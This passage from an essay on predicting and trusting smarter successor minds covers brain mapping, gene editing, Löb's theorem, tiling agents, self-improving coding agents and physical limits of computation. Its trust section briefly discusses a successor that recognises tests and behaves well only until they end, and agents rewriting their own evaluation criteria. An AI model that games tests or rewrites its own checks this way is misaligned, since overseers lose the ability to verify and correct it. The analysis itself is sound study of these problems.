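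Deutsch says that people can make up for limited memory with pencils and computers. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that the understanding must then lie in the person and the pencil together. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that humans could revise their own source code than it is to Deutsch's claim. The specialists and their computers only have to understand the brain well enough to improve it, and the improved person may then need less help.

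### Where the information is

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds. Researchers have already read all of it. They published the first gapless human genome in 2022, without the Y chromosome, and added the Y a year later.

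But the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 100 trillion synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. Identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, so listing where each synapse leads would take about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times as much data as the genome contains. That list would still leave out how strong each synapse is.

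A short recipe can produce a complicated structure, as a few lines of code can draw an endlessly detailed pattern. The genome works more like such a recipe, and it needs a womb, a childhood and a good deal of chance to produce an adult mind. Chance matters even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that some synapses differ between worms with identical genes.

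A person's "source code" could mean her genome, which has a large influence on how capable she can become, or the wiring and chemistry of her brain, which hold what she knows and remembers. The genome might be enough for someone who wants cleverer descendants, but improving a particular adult requires knowing at least some of her brain's wiring and chemistry.

### Reading a brain

Researchers make a map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, by preserving the brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. This process destroys the brain, so they have to take any measurements of the neurons' activity first. The table shows the state of this work in autumn 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

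| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to synapses | Recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons |
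| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Very small samples |

In the human sample, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 cells out of roughly 16,000.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. The photographs would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though the best compression methods might reduce that about a hundredfold, to around 20 exabytes. These are problems of money and engineering, and artificial intelligence has already considerably reduced the amount of checking done by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to mapping a whole mammalian brain, since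 researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. They are much less hopeful about recording every neuron in a living brain.

The worm is a better test of the third premise. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years' work. Nearly forty years later, models of the worm could crawl and follow a simple zigzag course, but nobody had reproduced its full behaviour, which includes finding food, sleeping and learning from experience. Researchers taking another approach trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, but the networks could predict neural activity only about twenty seconds ahead.

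One reason is that the diagram leaves out too much. An electron microscope shows where neurons touch but reveals little about the molecules that determine what a signal does when it arrives. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, because neurons also affect one another with chemicals released outside the synapses.

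This failure is discouraging, but it doesn't establish a limit on human understanding. The tools for switching on single neurons in the worm date only from 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The failure does show that people can have a complete wiring diagram of a very small brain for decades without knowing how to improve or even imitate that brain.

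### Copying a mind without understanding it

Perhaps a computer could run a detailed enough scan of a brain, and the result would think as the original did even if nobody understood why. Zanichelli and colleagues would call the result an emulation only if it behaved like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary may write just as she did, but when asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it will probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it didn't.

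An emulation on faster hardware would think faster, but Vinge pointed out, in the messages collected by Finney and colleagues, that this gives only the weak kind of superhumanity. Such people "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would remain within the limits of "the original blueprint".

Experimenters could improve on the blueprint without understanding it by altering copies more or less at random and keeping those that did better. Evolution produced human minds this way, without any understanding of how they work. *The quantum leap intelligence problem* likewise attributes much of human knowledge to trial, error and accident. The third premise is therefore stronger than the argument requires, provided that someone can recognise an improvement. But most random changes to a working brain would do harm, and each failed copy might be a person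 who suffers as a result.

### Revising the genes

Pearce, a British philosopher, prefers to work on living people, partly because he believes that digital computers aren't conscious and sees no sign that they will be. He proposes two methods. In the first, parents choose and later design their children's genes. He concedes that this would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to produce posthuman minds. A change to an embryo takes about twenty years to show its full effect in an adult, so ten rounds would take two centuries. In the second, adults he calls "biohackers" change their own genes, first one at a time and eventually by the hundred, using software to model the effects. Each gain in intelligence would help them choose the next change. He expects only a small fraction of them to understand the genome at the level of its letters, since the rest could use convenient tools, much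 as most computer users never see machine code.

The first difficulty is the number of genes involved. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues compared the genomes of about three million people and found nearly 4,000 places where DNA differences correlate with years of schooling. A score based on the whole genome accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling between people. The score's effect was only about half as large within families, which suggests that part of it reflects the homes people grow up in. Schooling is also a rough proxy for intelligence. A place in the genome that correlates with more schooling may only be near the DNA letter that makes the difference, so an editor wouldn't yet know what to change.

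Large numbers of small genetic effects can also be a reason for optimism. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each person had a helpful or an unhelpful letter at each of 10,000 places in the genome. The average person would have 5,000 helpful letters, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, whereas the cleverest person alive is probably about six above. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used similar arithmetic to argue that far more intelligent humans are possible.

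Predictions of large gains from editing many genes assume that the effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed. Chicken breeders have pushed growth rates well outside the original range, so gains can continue for a long way, but the birds often have bad legs and weak hearts. Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B, which learn better but also seem to feel more pain. He imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of another gene to dull the pain. Each correction may need correcting in turn, and with a thousand changes there are 499,500 pairs that might interact.

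Gene editing itself is at a much earlier stage. Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR in late 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, alter one stretch of DNA in them and put them back. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor made for him alone, which corrected a single wrong DNA letter in liver cells. Nobody has safely changed thousands of places in the DNA of a healthy adult's neurons. Doing so might not help much, since many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is forming.

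Pearce admits that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most of them, which is partly why he expects people to experiment on themselves. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, in a reply printed with Pearce's chapter, thinks they would get stuck fixing the problems their changes caused. Roboticists in the 1980s hoped to build intelligence in layers, testing each layer before adding the next. The second layer caused faults in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the original work. Software that could test a revised person in advance would have to simulate a whole human being in a realistic world, and anyone who could write it would already have about as much understanding of people as the revisions were supposed to give us.

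This last objection seems to me the most serious, though it counts more against large changes than small ones. A doctor can test a modest change on a few volunteers without simulating anything. But modest changes to humans take time, while programmers, as Pearce himself notes, can copy, edit and test a program cheaply and quickly. If the superior minds are programs, humans might improve in every generation and still fall further behind.

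The improvements might also run out. If the first round adds 10 points on some measure of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 20. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs and genetic engineering. Pearce answers a related worry, that evolution is stuck at a design which any small change would make worse. He argues that intelligent designers can make several changes at once, and so reach better designs that natural selection never could. That is true, but the designers have to know roughly what the better design is.

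### The receding horizon

Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 email discussion that even if people overcame all these obstacles and improved themselves repeatedly, they would never reach a singularity. He thought of it as the horizon of a particular person's vision. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future", he wrote, because as people approach it their intelligence grows, so they see further and what once looked incomprehensible becomes ordinary. Each generation would still regard itself as human. He added that we may already be beyond the horizon of people with much less technology.

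Vinge largely agreed that people who became greater than human would be right to regard the singularity as a horizon, and that they might take the change in their stride. But he objected that a horizon needs a traveller who remains the same person throughout the journey, and he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child is in one sense an enhanced embryo, but it would be odd to tell a four-cell embryo that it will one day understand arithmetic, because the embryo has no mind that could continue into the child's.

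The comparison is less apt if the change is gradual. A ten-year-old grows into an adult who remembers being ten and still cares about some of the same things, and most of us think she is the same person and has learned. Revisions that kept memory and character at each step might be like that. But keeping most of yourself at each step doesn't guarantee that much is left after a thousand steps.

The receding horizon has another difficulty besides identity. Lorrey's argument, if it is right, shows that each generation of improved people could see some distance ahead, but not that the first generation could foresee the last. In Italy, every generation from the Romans onwards could talk to its parents and its children, yet a Roman of Caesar's time couldn't follow a conversation in modern Italian.

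The same goes for the blog post's claim that posthumans will have taken a path that we can follow. To follow it, we would have to change into something like them, and the changed people would then be the ones who understand. According to the post, a single posthuman whose motives and actions we couldn't understand would refute the claim. But an observer who failed to understand a posthuman could always say that he hadn't understood it *yet*.

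### Inside and outside

Hutter describes how an intelligence explosion would look to people who join it and to people who stay out. For the insiders, he imagines a society of minds living as software in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings together, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Suppose the speed doubles after every two years of their own time. On an outside clock, the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and all the rounds together four years. The insiders would live through an endless series of ordinary two-year periods, though Hutter expects physics to stop the process before it gets that far. If the extra computing power goes into making more minds instead, no individual becomes cleverer, though the society as a whole might.

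What outsiders see depends on whether the explosion is inward or outward. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers. For a while outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall behind, since a society running a thousand times faster produces nearly three years of history a day. Later they can measure only crude quantities such as heat. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders lose the competition for resources and can only flee.

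Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside. Insiders would notice no break, and outsiders couldn't recognise what they were seeing as intelligence. He supports the claim about outsiders by noting that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise, so an efficient society might look like noise too.

That seems truer of its messages than of its actions. Anyone watching can see that the computers use power and that the factories make more computers, whether or not the traffic between them looks random. Hutter also allows that insiders might talk to outsiders for a time, slowly and in small pieces. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders could understand the recordings for as long as they could make them, but he thinks it unlikely that humans are that close.

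Lorrey and Vinge can therefore both be right, since Lorrey describes the change as insiders would experience it and Vinge describes the wall that outsiders would see. People can move from one group to the other, but Hutter doubts that they could do so without changing. If someone kept adding computing power to her brain, the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological part was superfluous.

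Even if every premise of the source code argument is true, it concerns what later minds could come to know, and it gives present humans almost no basis for predicting what those minds will do. It would help them indirectly if the changes came slowly enough for each generation to foresee the next step and refuse it or choose another. Over many generations, people could probably predict only general features, just as a Roman could have predicted that Italian would have a word for bread but not how the language would sound.

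## Whether a mind can trust a successor smarter than itself

Under Vinge's Principle, people who revise their own minds or build cleverer ones can't predict everything the new minds will think, so they have to approve each change without that knowledge. A superintelligence building something better than itself would be in the same position. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a mind, especially one like your own, whose exact behaviour you can't predict.

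Deep Blue's programmers trusted their program without knowing what moves it would make when they ran it against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would search for winning moves and be good at finding them. A chess player trusts her own future thinking in the same way when she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she expects it to help.

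How well a mind can reason about a smarter successor affects how far ahead anyone can forecast. A forecaster who is confident that a strong agent will get what it wants can use that confidence only if they know what it wants. If each mind can ensure that its successor keeps its aims, we can learn something about all the later minds from the aims of the first. Otherwise, what we know about the first mind's aims may be out of date after a few successors.

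### Approving a design

Suppose a program, A, operates the gates of a dam above a town. It has a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, T, covering arithmetic and the behaviour of the dam. A takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. Otherwise it leaves the gates alone, which is always safe at this dam. A could hand over control to B, a program that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs a hundred times faster.

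A can't go through B's future actions one by one, because B will meet water levels that A hasn't seen and find proofs that A hasn't found. It needs a general statement instead:

For every action *a*, if B takes *a*, then *a* is safe.

An action here includes its circumstances, such as opening gate 3 when the lake is 40 metres deep. Arbital's rule is that we should mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". Programmers often prove statements like this. For example, the guarantee that two sorting routines always produce the same order covers every possible list without naming any. But B's actions depend on what it can prove, so a guarantee about B also has to deal with proofs.

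*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares and explains why they studied agents that act only on proofs. The usual model of rational choice has an agent pick the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results. In its standard form, the model assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which would include everything its successor, B, will do. The model therefore leaves out the difficulty of reasoning about a successor whose actions the agent can't fully predict. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considers proof the best formal model we have of abstract reasoning about a successor.

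### Löb's theorem

A would like to argue that B acts only on proofs in T, and that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A proof system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

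The theorem applies to any T that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Its proof relies on three properties of such systems:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, since it can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that □P → □□P.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then P", or □S → P. The argument then goes as follows:

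1. T proves S → (□S → P), from the way we constructed S.
2. By the first two properties, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By the third property, T proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
4. We supposed that T proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
6. By the first property, T proves □S, and step 4 then gives P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

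### Why A can't approve B

At the dam, A's reasoning would have to run like this:

1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, or else it leaves the gates alone. (A can prove this by reading B's code.)
2. Leaving the gates alone is safe.
3. For every action *a*, if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.
4. So every action that B takes is safe.

The reasoning fails at the third line. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that line for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. To prove it for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates at night above a sleeping town. A therefore can't approve B by this argument, even if T is perfectly reliable and B would never hurt anybody. A couldn't even approve an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in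 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle doesn't arise if B only gives advice. B could send A a proof that opening gate 3 is safe, and A could check the proof line by line and open the gate itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting one judgement, as A does here, from affirming in advance any judgement the successor might make. It suggests letting the new agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean limiting the parts of its code that it may rewrite. The drawback is that the dam can't respond until A has checked everything.

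The problem also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agency in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this but give up some of the usual assumptions about what a rational agent knows or believes.

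### The button that nobody presses

Löb's theorem shows that adding the missing line to T as an axiom would produce a system that proves everything. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a more intuitive reason not to add it.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice tomorrow, running the same code. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait today. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

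This "procrastination paradox" can arise without formal logic if an agent trusts its later reasoning enough. An agent limited by the Löbian obstacle would press the button at once, because it couldn't justify leaving the job to its successor. A good solution would therefore have to let A trust B enough to build it, without letting every agent in the chain leave the work to the next one.

### Ways round the obstacle

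More modestly, A could reason that if T is reliable, then B is safe, and act on that. But A would then be acting on proofs in a stronger system, T plus the assumption that T is reliable. A could trust a successor that used only T, but not one that, like A, acted on proofs in the stronger system.

Repeating this move gives a chain of systems, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The first system, T₀, consists of the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the successor uses T₀, and this method can't justify another rewrite. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would postpone the end, but each successor would still have to use a weaker system than its maker, even if it was much better at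 finding proofs.

To prove that every system in the chain is consistent, mathematicians must assume, beyond the standard axioms, that a very large infinite set exists. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) needed a similar assumption when they implemented a version of this trust in working software. Their program lets an existing proof checker accept what a copy of its own logic proves.

This work is called "tiling agents" because each agent builds another very like itself, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Continuing the pattern forever requires an endless supply of systems. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of them, each of which can prove that the next is right about claims of the form "at every time *t*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. For example, "the lake never rises above the wall" has this form if a computer can work out how the dam behaves. An agent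 that uses these systems can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

The restriction excludes some important promises, such as "someone will press the button one day", but allows "someone will press the button by noon on Friday". This kind of trust therefore suits deadlines and prohibitions better than open-ended good intentions. Fallenstein and Soares regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

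A different objection, made in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because they rest on assumed probabilities about its surroundings and its own memory. That is a fair objection to proofs about the lake. A proof that B never opens the gates when the gauge reads above 40 metres is of little use if the gauge sticks. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and doubts about the gauge are no reason to doubt what B's code does with a reading.

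### Probable trust

Perhaps A only needs to be very confident in B, without a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" means a probability of 10 per cent. The program sets prices so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues call any system of prices that meets this condition a logical inductor.

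Over time, a logical inductor becomes almost certain that T contains no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, however fast that length grows from day to day. It never becomes certain that T contains no contradiction at all. It also comes to trust its own future judgement in the following sense. If X is a quantity and E_n(X) is the inductor's estimate of it on day *n*, then

E_n(X) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X)),

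where f(n) is a later day. Today's estimate roughly equals what the inductor expects its later estimate to be, so it never thinks that X is low while expecting to learn that X is high.

The inductor can't always trust its later self if it knows exactly what probabilities that later self will assign. Consider the claim "on day 100 the inductor will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent". If the inductor learned in advance that the day-100 probability would be 80 per cent or more, it would know that the claim was false, and it would be foolish to defer to its later self. With claims of this type, the inductor's probabilities settle so close to 80 per cent that no fast method can tell which side they will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states the self-trust result for a reasoner that knows its future beliefs only to limited precision.

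This removes much of the paradox, but it wouldn't let A hand over the dam. The theorems describe long-run behaviour and give only weak guarantees about how long that takes, so the town could flood before they apply. The algorithm is also far too slow to use and doesn't make decisions. It learns to trust later stages of itself, whereas A wants to know whether to trust a new design.

Using probabilities doesn't automatically remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had almost the same paradox. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is more hopeful about estimates that can be revised, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to a reasoner that can take back its conclusions.

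Without proof, the chance of a mistaken approval also grows as the chain of successors gets longer. If each mind's approval of its successor independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that a hundred in a row are all right is about 37 per cent.

### Gödel machines, by proof and by trial

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it as the first concept of a fully self-referential solver, but notes that building one was not feasible until capable language models became available.

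Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle, because it can't show that a successor using the same axioms is reliable. It also has an odder problem. To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove that rewriting is better than carrying on unchanged. But it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case it might "prove" anything if it carried on, and might take the best possible action by accident. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

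Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one programming agent, which consists of ordinary Python code wrapped around a language model. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
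3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on the main test, the best agent solved far more problems than the original. The problems in SWE-bench are repairs to real software, and those in Polyglot are exercises in several programming languages.

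| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after swapping in the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after swapping in the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements were the sort a human programmer might make. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. Another version kept only the latest agent and also did worse, because one bad change could spoil everything after it. In the line of agents that led to the best one, performance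 had dropped twice along the way.

Each leading agent was tested on 200 problems, so the rise from 20 to 50 per cent is too large to be chance, though choosing the best of dozens of agents will have inflated the final score a little. The gains also carried over to other models and tests. But the method improved only the agents' tools and left the language model inside them unchanged. The scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the method could do with stronger ones.

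### What a test leaves open

A proof about a successor covers every action it could take, not just the sample that tests cover. An agent that does something disastrous in one situation out of a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of passing 200 independent tests. In a million later situations, it would do about a thousand disastrous things. More tests help only if they resemble the situations the agent will meet, and a successor with new abilities will meet new situations. A clever enough successor might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

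A score also covers only what its designers thought to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over generations while the code becomes harder for people to understand. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they ran in isolation and under supervision.

A score can mislead even as a measure of progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming problems will be better at improving itself. This is reasonable when self-improvement is a programming problem, but less so in other fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. That measure is closer to what a builder wants to know, but it is only available after the agent has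 produced descendants.

Zhang and colleagues also prevented the agents from changing part of the system, including the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, newer systems also let agents edit the procedure for making changes. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that something always has to stay fixed. If a program can rewrite its test for whether a new version is still the same program, a version that fails the old test may pass the new one. Whether the program has survived then depends on which test we choose.

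Identity matters less to A than who applies the test. A can hold B to A's own standard before handing over the dam, but it can't hold B's successors to that standard if B is free to change it.

One compromise is to use a small proof checker that the model can never modify. A language model can propose any change, together with a proof that the changed program still has certain properties, and the checker accepts or rejects it. This works only for properties that someone can state exactly, such as never opening two gates at once, so benchmarks would still be needed to test for other properties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts less than full proof, requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that the formal obstacles limit self-improvement but don't rule it out.

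### AI-led research in 2026

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay about this, *When AI builds itself*. According to the essay, AI systems reproduced the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

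The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, now that Claude writes so much of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that the time taken by the other parts of a job limits how much is gained by speeding up one part. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before.

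The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises the three futures described in the June essay. The trend might stall, people might keep setting the direction while machines do most of the work, or the machines might improve themselves without people. Anthropic placed itself in the second.

People on that path are in the same position as A when B only gives advice. If they check everything, the work goes no faster than they can read. To go faster, they would have to let models check other models' work, and then they would need grounds for trusting those models.

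## What physics and computation rule out for any intelligence

Every mind in a chain of successors has to work within the laws of physics, however long the chain grows and whatever the later minds want. We can therefore often discover what a future machine won't do without knowing how anyone will build it. Some people who discussed the singularity in the 1990s expected technology to make possible everything that physics allows, and concluded that there was no point in trying to say more. Nielsen, the quantum physicist who defined prediction for the 1998 debate, called this the Defeatist Hypothesis. He replied that even if technology does reach the limits of physics, somebody still has to work out where those limits are.

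### Faster-than-light messages and quantum copies

One of Nielsen's examples comes from Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Suppose a spaceship passes Earth at 60 per cent of the speed of light, and the pilot and a friend on Earth both set their clocks to zero as it passes. According to the theory, each will find the other's clock running at 80 per cent of the rate of their own. Suppose also that each has a transmitter whose messages arrive instantly by the sender's reckoning.

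1. The friend sends a question when her clock shows ten years. By her reckoning the pilot's clock shows eight years at that moment, so that is when he receives it.
2. He answers at once. By his reckoning her clock is the slow one, and it shows 80 per cent of eight years, which is 6.4 years.
3. His answer therefore reaches her 3.6 years before she asks the question.

Under special relativity, anyone who could send messages faster than light could also send them into the past. A person could then read the answer to a question before asking it, and decide not to ask. Nielsen thought it very likely that nobody can send messages faster than light, since there is no evidence that anyone can send them into the past. The argument applies to any transmitter, including ones nobody has imagined.

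His other example is a device that copies unknown quantum states. A particle of light, or photon, can be polarised vertically (V), horizontally (H) or diagonally. Quantum mechanics describes the diagonal photon as an equal combination of the other two, which we can write as V + H if we leave out a scale factor. Suppose a machine copies vertical and horizontal photons correctly, so that V becomes VV and H becomes HH. Quantum mechanics also requires the machine to act on each part of a combination separately, so it turns V + H into VV + HH. But two diagonal photons would be

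(V + H)(V + H) = VV + VH + HV + HH,

which is a different state. No machine can therefore copy every photon that someone might put into it. An eavesdropper who intercepts a secret key sent in single photons can't keep a perfect copy and pass on the original, however intelligent she is.

Two groups of researchers published this result in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even if we had a complete theory of physics, we might still have a lot of work to do to find the limits it implies. That is encouraging for forecasters. But if physicists could overlook a short proof for half a century, they may also have overlooked things that known physics permits, and a superior mind might find those first.

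### How much a star can pay for

Some limits come with numbers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum price for erasing information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 becomes 0 either way when a computer erases it. The basic laws of physics never merge two different pasts into one state, so the difference has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules as heat. The minimum heat is

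E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a civilisation that used all of it could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gets much the same figure, about 10^47, for a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors surrounding a star) at 290 K.

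A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys. If trying each one took a single erasure, the Sun-powered computer would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. This rules out trying every key on such a computer, but it doesn't rule out other attacks. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 3 × 10^38 steps, and an attacker could also steal the key without searching for it.

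The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, but refrigerating the processor doesn't help, because pumping the heat out to a warmer surface uses at least as much energy as it saves. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) shows that the minimum depends on the temperature of the machine's outer surface, and that it is a quarter lower when the heat leaves as radiation. A colder surface has to be much larger to shed the same heat. Halving its temperature allows twice as many erasures from the same energy but requires sixteen times the area. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) notes that a larger, colder sphere also extracts more useful energy from starlight, but still finds strongly diminishing returns. Even at 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation in space, each unit of energy would allow only about 110 times as many erasures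 as at 300 K.

A sphere at 300 K would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate the Sun's entire output, and light would take 28 minutes to cross it. Its parts would have to do most of their computation independently. This gives some physical support to Vinge's guess that a strongly superhuman intelligence would consist of many cooperating parts, at least if it were very large.

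Avoiding erasure saves far more energy than cooling does. Von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must release this much heat, but Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output determines its input. AND gives 0 for three pairs of inputs, so it loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing anything. This takes extra time and memory, but with it the figure of 1.3 × 10^47 limits only how much a civilisation can erase, rather than how much it can compute.

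### The ultimate laptop

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out limits that apply to reversible machines too. Changing a bit means moving a physical system into a distinguishably different state. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the energy available gets larger. A computer with total energy E can therefore perform at most

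2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. Splitting the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then runs more slowly. For a laptop of one kilogram that turns all its mass into energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd also estimated its maximum memory by counting the distinct states available to that much energy in one litre, which gave about 2 × 10^31 bits.

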